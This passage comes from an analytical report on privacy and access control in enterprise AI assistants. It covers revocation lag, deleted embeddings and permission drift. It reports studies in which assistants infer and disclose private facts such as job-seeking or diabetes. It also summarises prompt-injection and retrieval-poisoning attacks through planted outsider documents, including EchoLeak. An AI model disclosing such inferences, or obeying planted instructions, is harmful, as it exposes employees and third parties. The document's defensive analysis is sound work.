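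Without instructions on what to keep private, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0% of the full set of chats. The strictest of three privacy instructions reduced this to 9.3%, but it also reduced the share of answers that used the employee's real preferences and constraints from 82% to 66%. Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked the models separate questions about who was present, who already knew the secret and whether it was appropriate to share it. The small Llama models often lost track of the people. The stronger models sometimes answered all the questions correctly but still leaked the secret.

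Limits on retrieval help more in a channel than in a private email, because the audience is known in advance and members usually want answers from shared documents. They help less when a single note records both that an employee has a chronic illness and that she can't take late shifts. The group needs to know about the shifts but should not learn about the illness. A retrieval limit would withhold the whole note, so an assistant that needs it has to rely on the model to leave out the illness or on a version that somebody has edited to remove it.

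Memory shared by several assistants has a similar problem. When Gupta and colleagues gave each employee's assistant access to both a private and a shared memory, the assistants found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed and sent fewer inappropriate facts in messages to each other. But the share of restricted facts that reached somebody without the right to see them rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instruction. The assistants had stopped asking each other for facts and were reading them from the shared memory instead, so someone auditing only the messages would have seen an improvement. A permission check is appropriate here, such as Sibo Liu's design, in which each remembered fact carries a list of the people allowed to read it.

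### When harmless documents add up to a secret

Tom wants to know what Priya earns and can't read the pay file. Three documents are open to all staff:

- a budget summary, which puts the annual salary bill for Priya's team at £271,400 on 1 March
- the next summary, which puts it at £319,600 on 1 April
- a newsletter, which welcomes Priya to the team in March and mentions no other arrivals or departures

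If nobody else's pay changed, Priya's salary is £319,600 − £271,400 = £48,200. Tom is allowed to read all three documents, and none of them contains a salary. The theoretical guarantee for limited retrieval still holds, because his answer would be the same if the pay file did not exist, but the guarantee does not stop him from working out Priya's salary.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) states the problem formally. A user's permission to read each of several resources doesn't settle whether the user should have a result that combines them. The paper calls this problem "genuinely unsolved in the general case" and cites an attack that succeeded in 71% of 14 company scenarios. The attack broke legitimate requests into subtasks that were each harmless but together violated security policy.

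Tom could do the subtraction by hand, but an assistant makes it easier and may also do it for someone who never asked. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare an expense report for his manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant bill, the calendar shows a lunch with Jason M., the contacts list identifies Jason as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes "non-compete validity". The assistant concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and says so in the report.

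Qiao and colleagues wrote 1,000 such cases, admitting a case only if the conclusion was sensitive, no single source supported it, and two or more sources together did. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the cases were built to encourage disclosure, so the rate does not measure how often it happens in offices. The design does show the limit of curation, because every source that held part of the secret also held something the task required, and excluding that source would have impaired the task.

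An assistant can also reveal a secret without stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had models answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals for users whose records suggested a private fact, such as diabetes or money trouble. A second model then read only the incoming message and the reply, and made three guesses at what the user might want to keep private. The researchers subtracted the second model's success rate on replies written without the sensitive records to account for lucky guesses.

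| Model, with a privacy instruction | Fact stated | Fact inferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |

The researchers took five replies to each message and counted a leak if any of them revealed the fact, so the rates for a single reply would be lower. A test that only searched for the word "diabetes" would have given these models a nearly perfect score. In one typical reply, the assistant asked a hotel for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. Huang and colleagues point out that it could have just asked whether the room had a refrigerator. The user may well want the assistant to know about the diabetes, so the fix has to change how the assistant writes its replies.

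Searches can leak in the same way. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) studied research assistants that read a company's private files and then search the web. Someone who can see the searches, such as the search provider, may be able to piece together what the files contain. In one example, an assistant searches twice about a grocer's online traffic growth in 2020, then searches for something else that grew by 15%, which suggests that the grocer's online traffic also grew by 15%. When the assistant used the small model Qwen3-4B, an observer could recover at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Training that rewarded correct answers and penalised revealing searches reduced this to 6.5% and raised the share of correct answers from 48.7% to 58.1%. Training for correct answers alone made the leaks worse.

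The leaks described so far were accidental. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested deliberate attempts by splitting a secret among several assistants and giving an attacker a correct plan for collecting the pieces. When the assistants simply reasoned step by step before answering, those using Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked only 31 to 39% of the sensitive requests, while 64 to 76% of harmless requests succeeded. When each assistant instead tried to work out what the questioner already knew and wanted, they blocked 89 to 97% of the sensitive requests, but only 53 to 62% of the harmless ones succeeded. The best compromise let the assistants pool their records of past questions and gave each one a veto. It blocked 86 to 90% of the sensitive requests and let 66 to 70% of the harmless ones succeed.

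Pooling the records helped because no single question in such an attack looks suspicious. Tom's assistant has the same problem if he reads the March summary on Monday and asks about the April one on Friday. Even if the assistant refuses to subtract one number from the other, Tom can do it himself.

Changing the documents is the better remedy against someone like Tom. If the firm rounded both salary bills to the nearest £10,000, he could conclude only that Priya earns between £40,000 and £60,000. But somebody has to notice that the two summaries and the newsletter can be combined to reveal her salary. A collection of 100,000 documents contains about five billion pairs, and far more sets of three. Curation can deal with known combinations, such as totals for small groups of people. For other combinations, a control on the model's behaviour can prevent accidental disclosures, but it can't stop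 a reader from combining the documents without the model.

### When an outsider wrote the document

A firm's index may also contain text from people it has no reason to trust, such as customers' emails, job applications and suppliers' proposals. The permissions on these documents can be correct, since staff need to read them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* explains that a planted document works only if it resembles the user's question closely enough for the search to select it and then leads the model to follow it over other evidence. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or to any of the firm's accounts.

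Planted text can contain false statements, such as the wrong bank details for a supplier, or instructions, which are the greater danger to confidential files. If a director's assistant obeys planted instructions, it does so with the director's permissions, as with Bob's message to Alice. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also began with an email.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one early attack produced the attacker's chosen answer for 97% of questions in a public collection by planting five passages per question. That attacker knew the questions in advance. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 31 describe attacks that don't require this knowledge and aim to influence answers to any future question on a topic or to extract as much of a collection as possible. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such broad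 aims.

Researchers have barely studied screening documents at admission, though it seems the obvious answer. Xu and colleagues found that the attacks in 42 of the 64 attack papers start by planting content before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus on that stage. Two of those four establish where a document came from, and the other two trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible. Most defences check passages after the search has selected them, looking for signs of tampering such as unnatural wording or disagreement with other sources. Recent attacks use fluent text that fits in with the rest of the collection, which removes many of those signs.

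A detection rate measured on fixed examples may therefore mean little once attackers know how the detector works. Xu and colleagues say that few defences have been tested against such attackers. The two they single out, RobustRAG and RAGShield, both act after retrieval, so there is little basis for estimating how far detection at admission would fall. RobustRAG offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising bad text. It processes passages separately and combines the results, so a limited number of planted passages can't control the answer. The guaranteed accuracy was 69 to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 31 to 38% on open ones, and the guarantee holds only if legitimate passages outweigh planted ones.

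Zhang and colleagues tested a detector of suspicious questions that did far worse once they disguised the attacks, which gives some idea of the risk. An attacker can also keep trying. If a screen catches 95% of malicious documents and its decisions are independent, someone who submits 20 different versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). An attacker who can learn from each rejection would do better.

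Narrower curation is more promising here if it relies on a document's origin instead of its wording. The firm could admit only documents that its own staff have written or approved, which would exclude a stranger's text however fluent it was. Xu and colleagues likewise recommend that defences rely more on provenance. The rule fails if an employee approves a bad document or an attacker takes over an employee's account. It would also prevent the firm from using the assistant to answer customers' emails or summarise job applications.

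A firm that wants those services can keep outsiders' documents in a separate index, used by an assistant that has no access to the pay file. If a director wants one assistant to read both, the firm has to restrict what that assistant may do after reading an outsider's document, for instance by requiring the director's approval before it sends anything or opens a web link.

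## Measurements of what an index keeps after access is revoked or a file is deleted

At 9 a.m. one Monday, the HR officer discovers that the whole firm can read the pay file, and she restricts it to herself and the four directors. If Tom clicks a link to the spreadsheet a minute later, the file store denies him access. The assistant may still answer him from the 400 salary chunks, because it checks the ACL that the indexing program copied on its last run, and that copy still gives everyone access. The revocation lag is the time between the correction and when the index enforces it.

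The index also holds copies of the file's text, embeddings and sensitivity label, and any of these can become out of date when the source changes. According to Microsoft, a changed label in Azure AI Search takes effect only after the next successful run of the indexing program. If runs keep failing, the old label stays in effect.

### How far an index can fall behind

The lag depends partly on where somebody changes the permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation on indexing SharePoint files, the indexer picks up a change to a file's own permissions on its next successful run. But many files inherit their permissions from a folder or site. The indexer doesn't detect changes made there, and the index "serves stale ACL data" until an administrator orders a refresh or somebody edits the file. The pay file inherited its open access from the project site, so if the HR officer corrects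 the site's settings instead of the file's, the index could go on admitting Tom indefinitely. Preview versions of this feature before May 2026 copied each file's ACL only once, so every later change needed a manual refresh.

Other vendors publish their update schedules. The table compares the schedules for Gemini Enterprise, a workplace assistant from Google Cloud; Microsoft's connectors, which copy material from outside services such as Salesforce into Copilot; and products from two smaller companies, Glean (*Connector refresh rates*) and Contextual AI.

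| Product | Permissions or group membership | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Enterprise | every 30 minutes to 7 days, as the customer chooses | full pass every 3 hours to 7 days |
| Copilot connectors | usually daily, more often since July 2026 | full pass usually daily |
| Glean | hourly for many sources | full pass every 30 minutes to 30 days, depending on the source |
| Contextual AI | hourly | changes every 3 hours |

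These are schedules, and the real delay can be longer. Glean warns that its figures are defaults, not guarantees, and that even when a source reports a change immediately, Glean still has to fetch and index it. *Copilot Connector Permissions*, from the document management software company Therefore, says that permission changes sent to Copilot usually take another three to six hours to take effect.

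Until recently, Microsoft's connectors updated permissions only during a full crawl, according to the company's product roadmap entry *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025).

Full passes matter most for deleted files. Google and Microsoft run quicker, incremental passes in between, which add new and changed items but ignore deletions. If the HR officer deletes the spreadsheet, an assistant of this kind could quote it until the next full pass. Glean's only scheduled pass over ordinary websites comes every 28 days, so a page could stay searchable for four weeks after someone takes it down.

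### Copied permissions and live checks

An assistant can avoid the lag by searching the file store directly, with the user's own account, when the user asks a question. The file store then applies its current permissions.

In a paper on rival assistants, based on tests in May 2026, Microsoft notes that when ChatGPT Enterprise or Gemini Enterprise uses synced copies of SharePoint files, access reflects permissions "as of the last sync". Microsoft sells a competing product, Copilot, and did not measure how long permissions stayed out of date. The note no longer applies to ChatGPT, because OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that syncing is no longer available and that members connect to live sources instead. The paper presents Copilot as a way to avoid stale permissions, but at the time Copilot's own connectors to outside services still usually copied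 permissions once a day. Microsoft has also offered live connectors since March 2026, according to Topedia's *Self-Serve Sync Connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (Preview)*.

Live search can be slower and give worse results than searching an index. Before it withdrew syncing, OpenAI told users that some apps could index content in advance for "faster responses and improved quality", and Google says that live search may give worse results because the content isn't in its index. Neither company quantifies the difference. Microsoft charges separately for live retrieval from SharePoint, and says this retrieval also applies sharing links and policies that the copied ACLs leave out.

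If the file store is down, a live search finds nothing, while a search that uses a copied ACL keeps working with the last recorded permissions and gives no sign that they are old. Azure AI Search combines the two designs. It copies each file's list of permitted groups but can look up who belongs to a SharePoint group when a question arrives. Removing a director from the group should therefore take effect at the next question, while removing the group from the file takes effect only after the indexing program runs again. Microsoft says the service returns an error and no results if the permission check fails.

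Another compromise is to search the index and then use a post-filter to check the few chosen documents against the source. Microsoft's paper recommends such a recheck to its competitors. It would block the salary rows on Monday morning with a handful of lookups. It can't help somebody who gained access that morning, because the old ACL has already excluded the file from the search. That mistake only withholds a document for a few hours, though.

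No check, live or copied, helps with access that nobody has revoked at the source.

### How many questions run on old permissions

A simple formula gives the size of the gap:

exposure = questions per hour × revocation lag in hours

Suppose the index syncs every 24 hours, and the people who lost access to the pay file ask the assistant a total of ten questions an hour, day and night. If the firm revoked their access just after a sync, 10 × 24 = 240 questions would run under the old permissions before the next sync. If it revoked access at a random point in the cycle, the average would be 120. Syncing hourly would lower the maximum to 10.

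The formula counts opportunities, and most of the 240 questions will have nothing to do with pay, but one question like Tom's is enough. The formula also helps separate serious delays from trivial ones. Budigi and Sirigiri measured a gap of 3.54 milliseconds between two related updates in their simulated split database. At ten questions an hour, about one question would fall in a gap that short for every 100,000 updates.

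Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a customer with highly sensitive documents that knowingly accepted a bounded delay before permission changes reached the index. Microsoft's engineers suggest reindexing sensitive material more often and having SharePoint trigger reindexing whenever permissions change.

Software agents make the same delay more dangerous because they work much faster. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives the general bound as *v* × *T*, where *v* is the agent's speed and *T* is how long its permission lasts without a fresh check. Parakhin, who works at Okta, simulated an agent that performs 100 operations per time step and loses its permission at the start.

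| How the agent loses access | Bound | Operations after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Its permission expires after 60 steps | speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| It checks every 23 steps | speed × (check interval + network delay) | 2,400 |
| A central service notifies it, which takes 5 steps | speed × network delay | 500 |
| Its permission expires after 50 operations | number of operations allowed | 50 |

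This scenario has no randomness, so the simulation does little more than confirm the arithmetic. The 120-fold gap between the first row and the last follows from Parakhin's choice of 60 steps and 50 operations. In another scenario, with slower agents and a limit of 60 operations, notification did better than the operation limit, averaging 14.9 unauthorised operations against 32.3.

A limit on the number of questions caps the exposure however fast they are asked. If a permission expires after *n* questions or a time *T*, whichever comes first, the exposure is at most the smaller of *n* and *v* × *T*, where *v* is the rate of questions. With limits of 50 questions and one hour, someone who asks ten questions an hour reaches the time limit first, after ten questions. An agent that asks ten questions a second could ask 36,000 in the hour, but the question limit stops it at 50. This works only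 if each renewal checks the current permissions at the source, because renewing against the index's old ACL would extend the outdated access.

Parakhin also points out that revoking a credential "does not revoke *knowledge*". An agent that has read 50 records still has them in its context, and Tom's chat history still contains Priya's salary.

### What deletion leaves in a vector index

Suppose the firm deletes the pay file, and a full pass sends the database of embeddings a command to remove the file's 400 chunks. Many such databases use HNSW, which searches by following links between embeddings, and removing an embedding would break some of those links. The database therefore usually marks the entry as deleted and leaves it out of the results, which is called soft deletion. The embedding stays on disk until the database clears out marked entries or somebody rebuilds the index.

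In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested whether three products keep embeddings after deletion. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia passages into each and deleted 500. ChromaDB correctly reported the passages as deleted, but the researchers read all 500 embeddings from its index file, practically unchanged. The type of index they tested in FAISS has no delete function, so an application can only hide entries. They couldn't read Weaviate's file format. Its disk use rose from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which suggests but doesn't prove that the embeddings were still there.

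The experiment used an existing program called Vec2Text to turn embeddings back into text. It guesses a text, computes its embedding, compares that with the target embedding and revises the guess to bring the two closer. A user couldn't do this through the assistant, because the attack requires reading the index's raw files, as a dishonest administrator or someone with a stolen backup could.

From 98 deleted biographies of living people, the program recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places. From 1,000 invented patient records, it recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but only 3.4% of drugs and none of the dates of birth or record numbers. If the same pattern held for the pay file, Priya's name would be more likely to be recovered than the figure £48,200.

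Some of these matches could be lucky guesses or come from similar passages that nobody deleted. The researchers therefore chose 50 deleted passages that named people or things found nowhere in the remaining text, and recovered a name from nine of them. When they fed the program random numbers instead of embeddings, it wrote a person's name in 42% of its outputs, but never the surname of anyone in the test records.

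The program seldom recovered the original wording. The Wikipedia passages averaged 0.207 on ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for words that two texts share in the same order. In a separate test, the researchers added enough noise to erase the embeddings completely, and the score was still 0.073, because any fluent English shares some common words with a given passage.

On 100 real intensive care records, the recovery method failed almost completely, with scores below 0.01. Chakraborttii and colleagues attribute this to the program, which was trained on Wikipedia-style text and handled doctors' shorthand poorly. They argue that the storage problem is the same because the embeddings were still on disk. Further training on medical text raised the score to 0.077, and a more thorough search for the best wording raised it to 0.232. But the extra training included notes from the same collection, and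 the 0.232 score covers only "retained records". The researchers don't explain which records they dropped.

The attack also scored only 0.020 on OpenAI embeddings. The paper says that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model a firm uses. To test this, it took texts already recovered from one model's embeddings and used other models to measure how similar they were to the originals. But it didn't recover text from the other models' embeddings.

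The evidence that deleted embeddings can stay on disk is therefore much stronger than the evidence that an attacker could read them. A firm would still be unwise to rely on the weakness of today's method, because an attacker could copy the files now and try to read them later with a better one.

### Encrypting, rebuilding and older copies

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the deleted embeddings and destroying the key. In their tests this reduced recovery to zero in every category, as expected, because encrypted data looks random without its key. The process took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings. It works only if the key is gone, and they warn that SQLite, a widely used small database, can leave deleted keys readable in its file. The encrypted entries also stay in the graph and interfere with searches, reducing the share of the ten nearest passages that a search found from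 100% to 90.4%, so the firm would still want to rebuild the index eventually.

In the paper's comparison, which assumes that the attacker copied the index file before the rebuild, as much text was recovered after rebuilding as under soft deletion. The same early copy would defeat the paper's own method, which encrypts an embedding only when somebody asks for its deletion and then destroys the key. Both methods work against an attacker who arrives later, provided that a firm that rebuilds its index also erases the old file. The main advantage of destroying the key is speed, since the rebuild took 2.25 seconds in the test and would take much longer on a large index.

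A deletion procedure therefore has to reach every copy:

| Copy | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|
| Chunks and keyword index | Delete every chunk that carries the document's identifier, in each index that holds it |
| Embeddings | Rebuild the index and erase the old file, or encrypt them and destroy the key |
| Caches and chat histories | Remove saved answers and retrieved passages that drew on the document |
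| Summaries | Delete them, or write them again without the document |
| Backups | Let them expire on a known date, or destroy their encryption keys |

Several of these steps take time, so the firm should first block the document's identifier in every search, which takes effect without waiting for a sync. Summaries are the hardest to find, because a paragraph on "pay trends in the sales team" may not mention the spreadsheet it was based on. The firm can trace the paragraph to that spreadsheet only if the assistant recorded its sources when it wrote the paragraph, as Sibo Liu's design for shared memory requires.

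ChromaDB returned no results for deleted passages whose embeddings were still on disk, so somebody has to inspect the stored files to confirm the deletion. This also matters legally, because Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, in certain cases, to have their personal data erased "without undue delay".

Restoring a backup can also undo a deletion. If the firm's index fails in June and an engineer restores the copy from May, the salary chunks return along with the ACL that let everyone read them. The firm therefore needs to keep a list of deletions separate from the index, and to apply it and refresh all permissions before anyone can search the restored copy.

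## Field studies of permission drift and overshared file stores

Even an index that syncs every minute can't fix the permissions on an open project site like the one where the HR officer saved the pay file. Such a site usually starts with a few members and opens up through permission drift, as people share things for good reasons and nobody later removes the access.

### One folder over five years

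The table gives an invented history of the site.

| Year | What happened | Could read the site | Needed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm sets up a site for the six people who are choosing new payroll software | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | An accountant asks to see a quotation, and the project manager adds the group Finance | 26 | 7 |
| 3 | The software goes live, and the project manager adds "everyone except external users" so that all staff can read the user guide | 400 | 400, for one file |
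| 4 | The project ends and the project manager leaves the firm | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | The HR officer saves the pay review there | 400 | 5 |

The Finance group has 14 direct members and contains a second group, Audit Support, with six more. The project manager didn't see their names when he typed "Finance" into the sharing box. In the third year he meant to share one file, but he changed the permissions of the whole site instead, because its files inherit them and one change was quicker than several. After he left, nobody there knew why the site was open. The HR officer, one of the original six, then saved her spreadsheet with the other payroll papers, and 395 people gained access to it, though nobody had shared it with them.

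Removing the "everyone" grant would not have fixed this, because it would only have restored the second year's list. Links can also preserve access. If a team member had once made a link that let anyone in the organisation open a file and pasted it into a chat, the link would keep working after somebody corrected the site's settings.

Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* uses almost the same example, a site with HR documents that is open to "everyone except external users". It warns that oversharing comes back after a clean-up as staff create new files, join groups and send more links.

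Job changes have the same effect, since people gain access for the new job and keep their access from the old one. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale reported a trading loss of $7.2 billion. The trader responsible had previously monitored trades and still had access rights from that job.

### Why nobody corrects it

That case comes from *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009), which reports interviews with 13 people who managed access at five universities and non-profit organisations. Three of the 11 interviews concerned file systems, and the other eight concerned doors, which increasingly run on similar software.

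The study found that the people who knew who should have access usually couldn't see the access list, while the administrators who could edit it didn't know who should be on it. Six administrators described staff changes that should have altered someone's access but that nobody had told them about. One, who ran a university department's file server, asked each folder's recorded owner to approve requests and quite often learned that the owner had left. Another disliked making exceptions for individuals because they were hard to remember afterwards.

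Smetters and Good (2009), in *How users use access control*, studied access settings directly by mining more than ten years of data from a company's document-sharing systems. They found that users rarely changed who could read something, but the rules they did set were complex. Users also belonged to more groups than people in earlier studies had reported. Beckerle and Martucci (2013), in *Formal Definitions for Usable Access Control Rule Sets*, add that the company was medium-sized and that its staff tended to save a file in a folder that already had suitable permissions, much as the HR officer did. Some rules were redundant, and some had effects that the users who set them hadn't expected.

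Permissions that rarely change are a warning sign in a company where people often change jobs. But the settings alone can't show that access is wrong, because only someone who knows the work can say whether, for example, an accountant still needs access to a quotation.

### A file server whose owners checked the results

Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg (2010), in *Baaz*, did ask the people who knew. At Microsoft Research India, they built a program, also called Baaz, that looks for people whose access differs slightly from their colleagues'. In August 2009 they started running it on a file server that their own organisation used for confidential documents. The server held 105,682 directories (folders), and the paper gives both 119 and 149 as the number of users in the organisation.

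The researchers assumed that people who work together are usually on an email list together, so Baaz compared the server's permissions with the organisation's email lists. If everyone in human resources can open a folder and so can one person from facilities, that person's access looks suspicious. The researchers then asked the administrator and the folders' owners whether each suspicion was right. They repeated the exercise once on an internal web server and once on the email lists, which they compared with the organisation chart. The table counts only suspicions that somebody had too much access.

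| Permissions examined | Flagged | Correct | Deliberate exceptions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File server | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Internal web pages | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Email lists | 18 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The ten faults on the file server gave seven people access to 1,639 directories they shouldn't have been able to read, or 1.6% of the total. The administrator fixed them at once. Most had arisen when somebody changed roles. One came from a new policy that the administrator had applied only to staff who joined after its announcement, and another from a misspelt name, which gave access to an unrelated employee. Baaz also found eight cases on the file server where people lacked access they needed.

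To see what Baaz had missed, the researchers checked 276 directories by hand, asking each owner who should lose access and who should gain it. Over two days, they found four more cases of excessive access. Two involved an email list that Baaz had no permission to read. In the other two, two of the three people who could open the folder should not have had access, so they did not differ from the majority.

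By this count Baaz found 10 of 14 known faults on a server that people used heavily and cared about. The data come from one small organisation in 2009, so the 1.6% figure can't be applied to a company with millions of files in Microsoft 365. But the evidence is unusually good because the owners confirmed that the access was a mistake. Das and colleagues also cite a report on four large financial organisations, where 50 to 90% of employees had more permissions than their role entitled them to.

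### Scans of current file stores

The recent scans are far larger, and companies that sell the remedy ran them. The *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025) from Varonis, which sells software that finds and locks down exposed data, covers 1,000 organisations and nearly 10 billion files and other items stored in the cloud. Its press release, *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb for Your Data* (2025), gives the source as the company's own risk assessments, which it offers free to potential customers. Organisations that accept such an offer may already suspect a problem.

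In 90% of the organisations, Copilot could reach sensitive files that were open to every employee. This figure may overstate the problem, because an organisation counts even if it has only one such file. If each organisation had a million files and mistakes were independent, an error rate of 2.3 files per million would be enough to expose at least one file in 90% of organisations. The averages are more informative. Varonis found that the average organisation had more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to all employees and about 15,000 accounts that were still enabled after their users had left. A few very large organisations could have raised these averages substantially, and the report gives no medians.

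Concentric AI, another seller of data security software, based its *Data Risk Report 2H 2025* (2025) on a selection of its customers in six industries from January to June 2025. The report doesn't give the number of customers. On average, each customer had more than two million sensitive records shared without restriction and more than four million "orphaned" records, which nobody had properly moved, archived or deleted.

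The method pushes these averages up. Concentric AI removed outliers and also left out every value below 1,000, assuming that those customers had already dealt with the problem. For example, if four customers have 200, 800, 4,000 and 10,000 exposed records, the average is 3,750, but it rises to 7,000 without the two smallest values.

The report found that 57% of the records customers shared with their whole organisation contained sensitive information. The share of all sensitive records that customers overshared could be much lower. For example, if a firm has 200,000 sensitive records and shares 10,000 records with everyone, 5,700 of them sensitive, it has overshared under 3% of its sensitive records. The report's descriptions of individual industries confuse these two measures. An older Concentric AI analysis of 550 million records used the second, more useful measure and found that 16% of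 business-critical data was overshared.

Each company used its own software to classify files as sensitive, so the software's errors affect all of these numbers. Unlike Das and colleagues, neither company asked the owners whether the access was a mistake. A salary scale that a firm deliberately publishes to all staff might therefore count as a sensitive file open to everyone.

Even so, two vendors with different software and customers found a great deal of open material, and the older studies explain how it would build up. Broad access to sensitive files is probably normal in large organisations, although the scans are not a reliable measure of how much of that access is unintended.

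### Surveys, and the missing count of harm

*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey by Syskit, which sells governance software for Microsoft 365. Syskit questioned 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Three-quarters of the organisations had deployed or tried an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% of respondents said they had completed a thorough review of permissions first.

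Respondents were also overconfident. Although 83% claimed to know exactly who could read sensitive data at any moment, only 4% could have given an auditor a full list within an hour, and 55% would have needed a day or more. Asked about specific faults, 41% said some SharePoint sites were open to all staff, and 33% said they had files shared with "Everyone". Varonis found sensitive files open to all employees in 90% of the organisations it scanned. The two samples differ, and firms that request a scan may have more overshared files than average, but some of the gap is probably because respondents didn't know what their own staff could open.

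*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, July 2026) reports a survey of security leaders by CoreView, another company that sells management software for Microsoft 365. Two-thirds of the organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot. The article attributes all of this to fear of exposing confidential data, but only 73% of those organisations, or about half of all respondents, gave as their reason that AI might surface internal confidential information.

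Delay doesn't seem to have lasted everywhere. ShareGate, a third seller of such software, surveyed nearly 1,800 IT staff in nine countries, and found that full deployments of Copilot had risen from 29% to 56% of organisations in a year. Muncaster (2026), in *Over 75% of Organizations Experience Microsoft 365 Governance Issues*, gives the figures that come closest to measuring actual disclosure:

- 29% of respondents said that Copilot or another AI tool had surfaced sensitive internal data it should not have been able to reach.
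- 77% of organisations had had some governance incident with Microsoft 365 in the past year, and sensitive content had reached the wrong people in 26% of those, which comes to one organisation in five.
- 38% of the organisations with an incident had left former employees or guests with access they should have lost.

These answers are self-reported, and each organisation counts once, however many cases it had. An administrator who typed "salaries" into Copilot as a test and was alarmed by the result could truthfully answer yes to the first question, as could a firm where everyone had read everyone else's pay. Two-thirds of respondents said they learn of incidents only afterwards, from audits or complaints, so many cases like Tom's would never reach the person filling in the survey.

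Syskit asked about a longer period, and 39% of its respondents confirmed a security incident in the past two years that they attributed to wrong settings or excessive access. Microsoft reports from its 2026 survey that 32% of organisations' data security incidents involved generative AI tools, but that figure would include incidents unrelated to permissions, such as an employee pasting a contract into a public chatbot.

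These studies don't measure how likely an overshared file is to harm somebody. To estimate that, a firm would need to know how often the assistant fetches such a file for a person who shouldn't have it, how often that person reads the passage, and what follows. Concentric AI's one figure on use doesn't help. It counted almost three million sensitive records "accessed" by Copilot at the average customer in six months, but only a little over 3,000 interactions between users and Copilot. At nearly 1,000 records per interaction, most of them can't have appeared in an answer.

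Studies that start from the harm have the opposite limitation. Bauer and colleagues cite a study of 49 insider attacks in which 59% of the attackers were former employees and 43% still had authorised access at the time. Old permissions clearly help some attackers, but the researchers selected only cases in which an attack took place, so the sample excludes the many former employees who kept their access and did nothing with it.

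### Reviews, expiry dates and owners

The obvious remedy is to have somebody review the access lists. In the study by Bauer and colleagues, one administrator sent every manager a monthly list of who could open which doors. Two people who received such lists read them once or twice a year and occasionally found somebody who shouldn't have been on them.

How long a mistake survives depends on both the interval between reviews, *T*, and the share of mistakes that each review catches, *c*. A mistake waits half an interval on average for its first review, and then a full interval for each review that misses it. If every review has the same chance of catching it, its average life is

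*T* × (1/*c* − 1/2)

If a review every six months catches 70% of mistakes, the average mistake lasts 5.6 months. If the review is monthly but people skim it and catch one mistake in six, the average is 5.5 months. These catch rates are invented. Sending lists more often doesn't help if readers give each one proportionately less attention.

Permission inheritance causes much of the trouble, but it also makes a careful review practical. Das and colleagues could check their server by hand in two days because, below the third level, they looked only at directories whose permissions differed from those of the directory above. That left 276 directories out of 105,682. The whole server had just 39 distinct sets of readers, leaving aside directories that only one person could open, and a reviewer can manage 39 lists of names.

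A program like Baaz can shorten the job further, but its main weakness matters a good deal for assistants. One of its two methods needs no email lists and works entirely from the permissions. Suppose the people in a set *U*₁ can read the folders in a large set *O*₁, and the people in a similar set *U*₂ can read a smaller set *O*₂. The method questions the extra people in *U*₂ if

|*U*₁ − *U*₂| / |*U*₁| < 0.5, |*U*₂ − *U*₁| / |*U*₁| < 0.5 and |*O*₂| / |*O*₁| < 0.5

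where the vertical bars mean the number of members and *U*₂ − *U*₁ means the people who are in *U*₂ but not in *U*₁. Say that the HR officer and the four directors can read 100 payroll folders, and that the same five and Tom can read three more. Tom is one extra person against five, or 0.2, and three folders against 100 is 0.03, so the program asks whether he needs those three.

The pay file has 395 extra readers against five, a ratio of 79. The program ignores it because that is far above the limit of 0.5. Das and colleagues assumed that large differences in access are deliberate. Comparing permissions with email lists wouldn't help either, since "everyone except external users" should match an all-staff list almost perfectly. Outlier detection finds the employee who kept access to one folder too many, but the grants that expose the most to an assistant don't look like outliers. A simple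 search can find those grants. Microsoft's *Data access governance reports* (2026) describes a report for administrators that lists items shared with "everyone" groups, though somebody still has to decide which of them were meant to be open.

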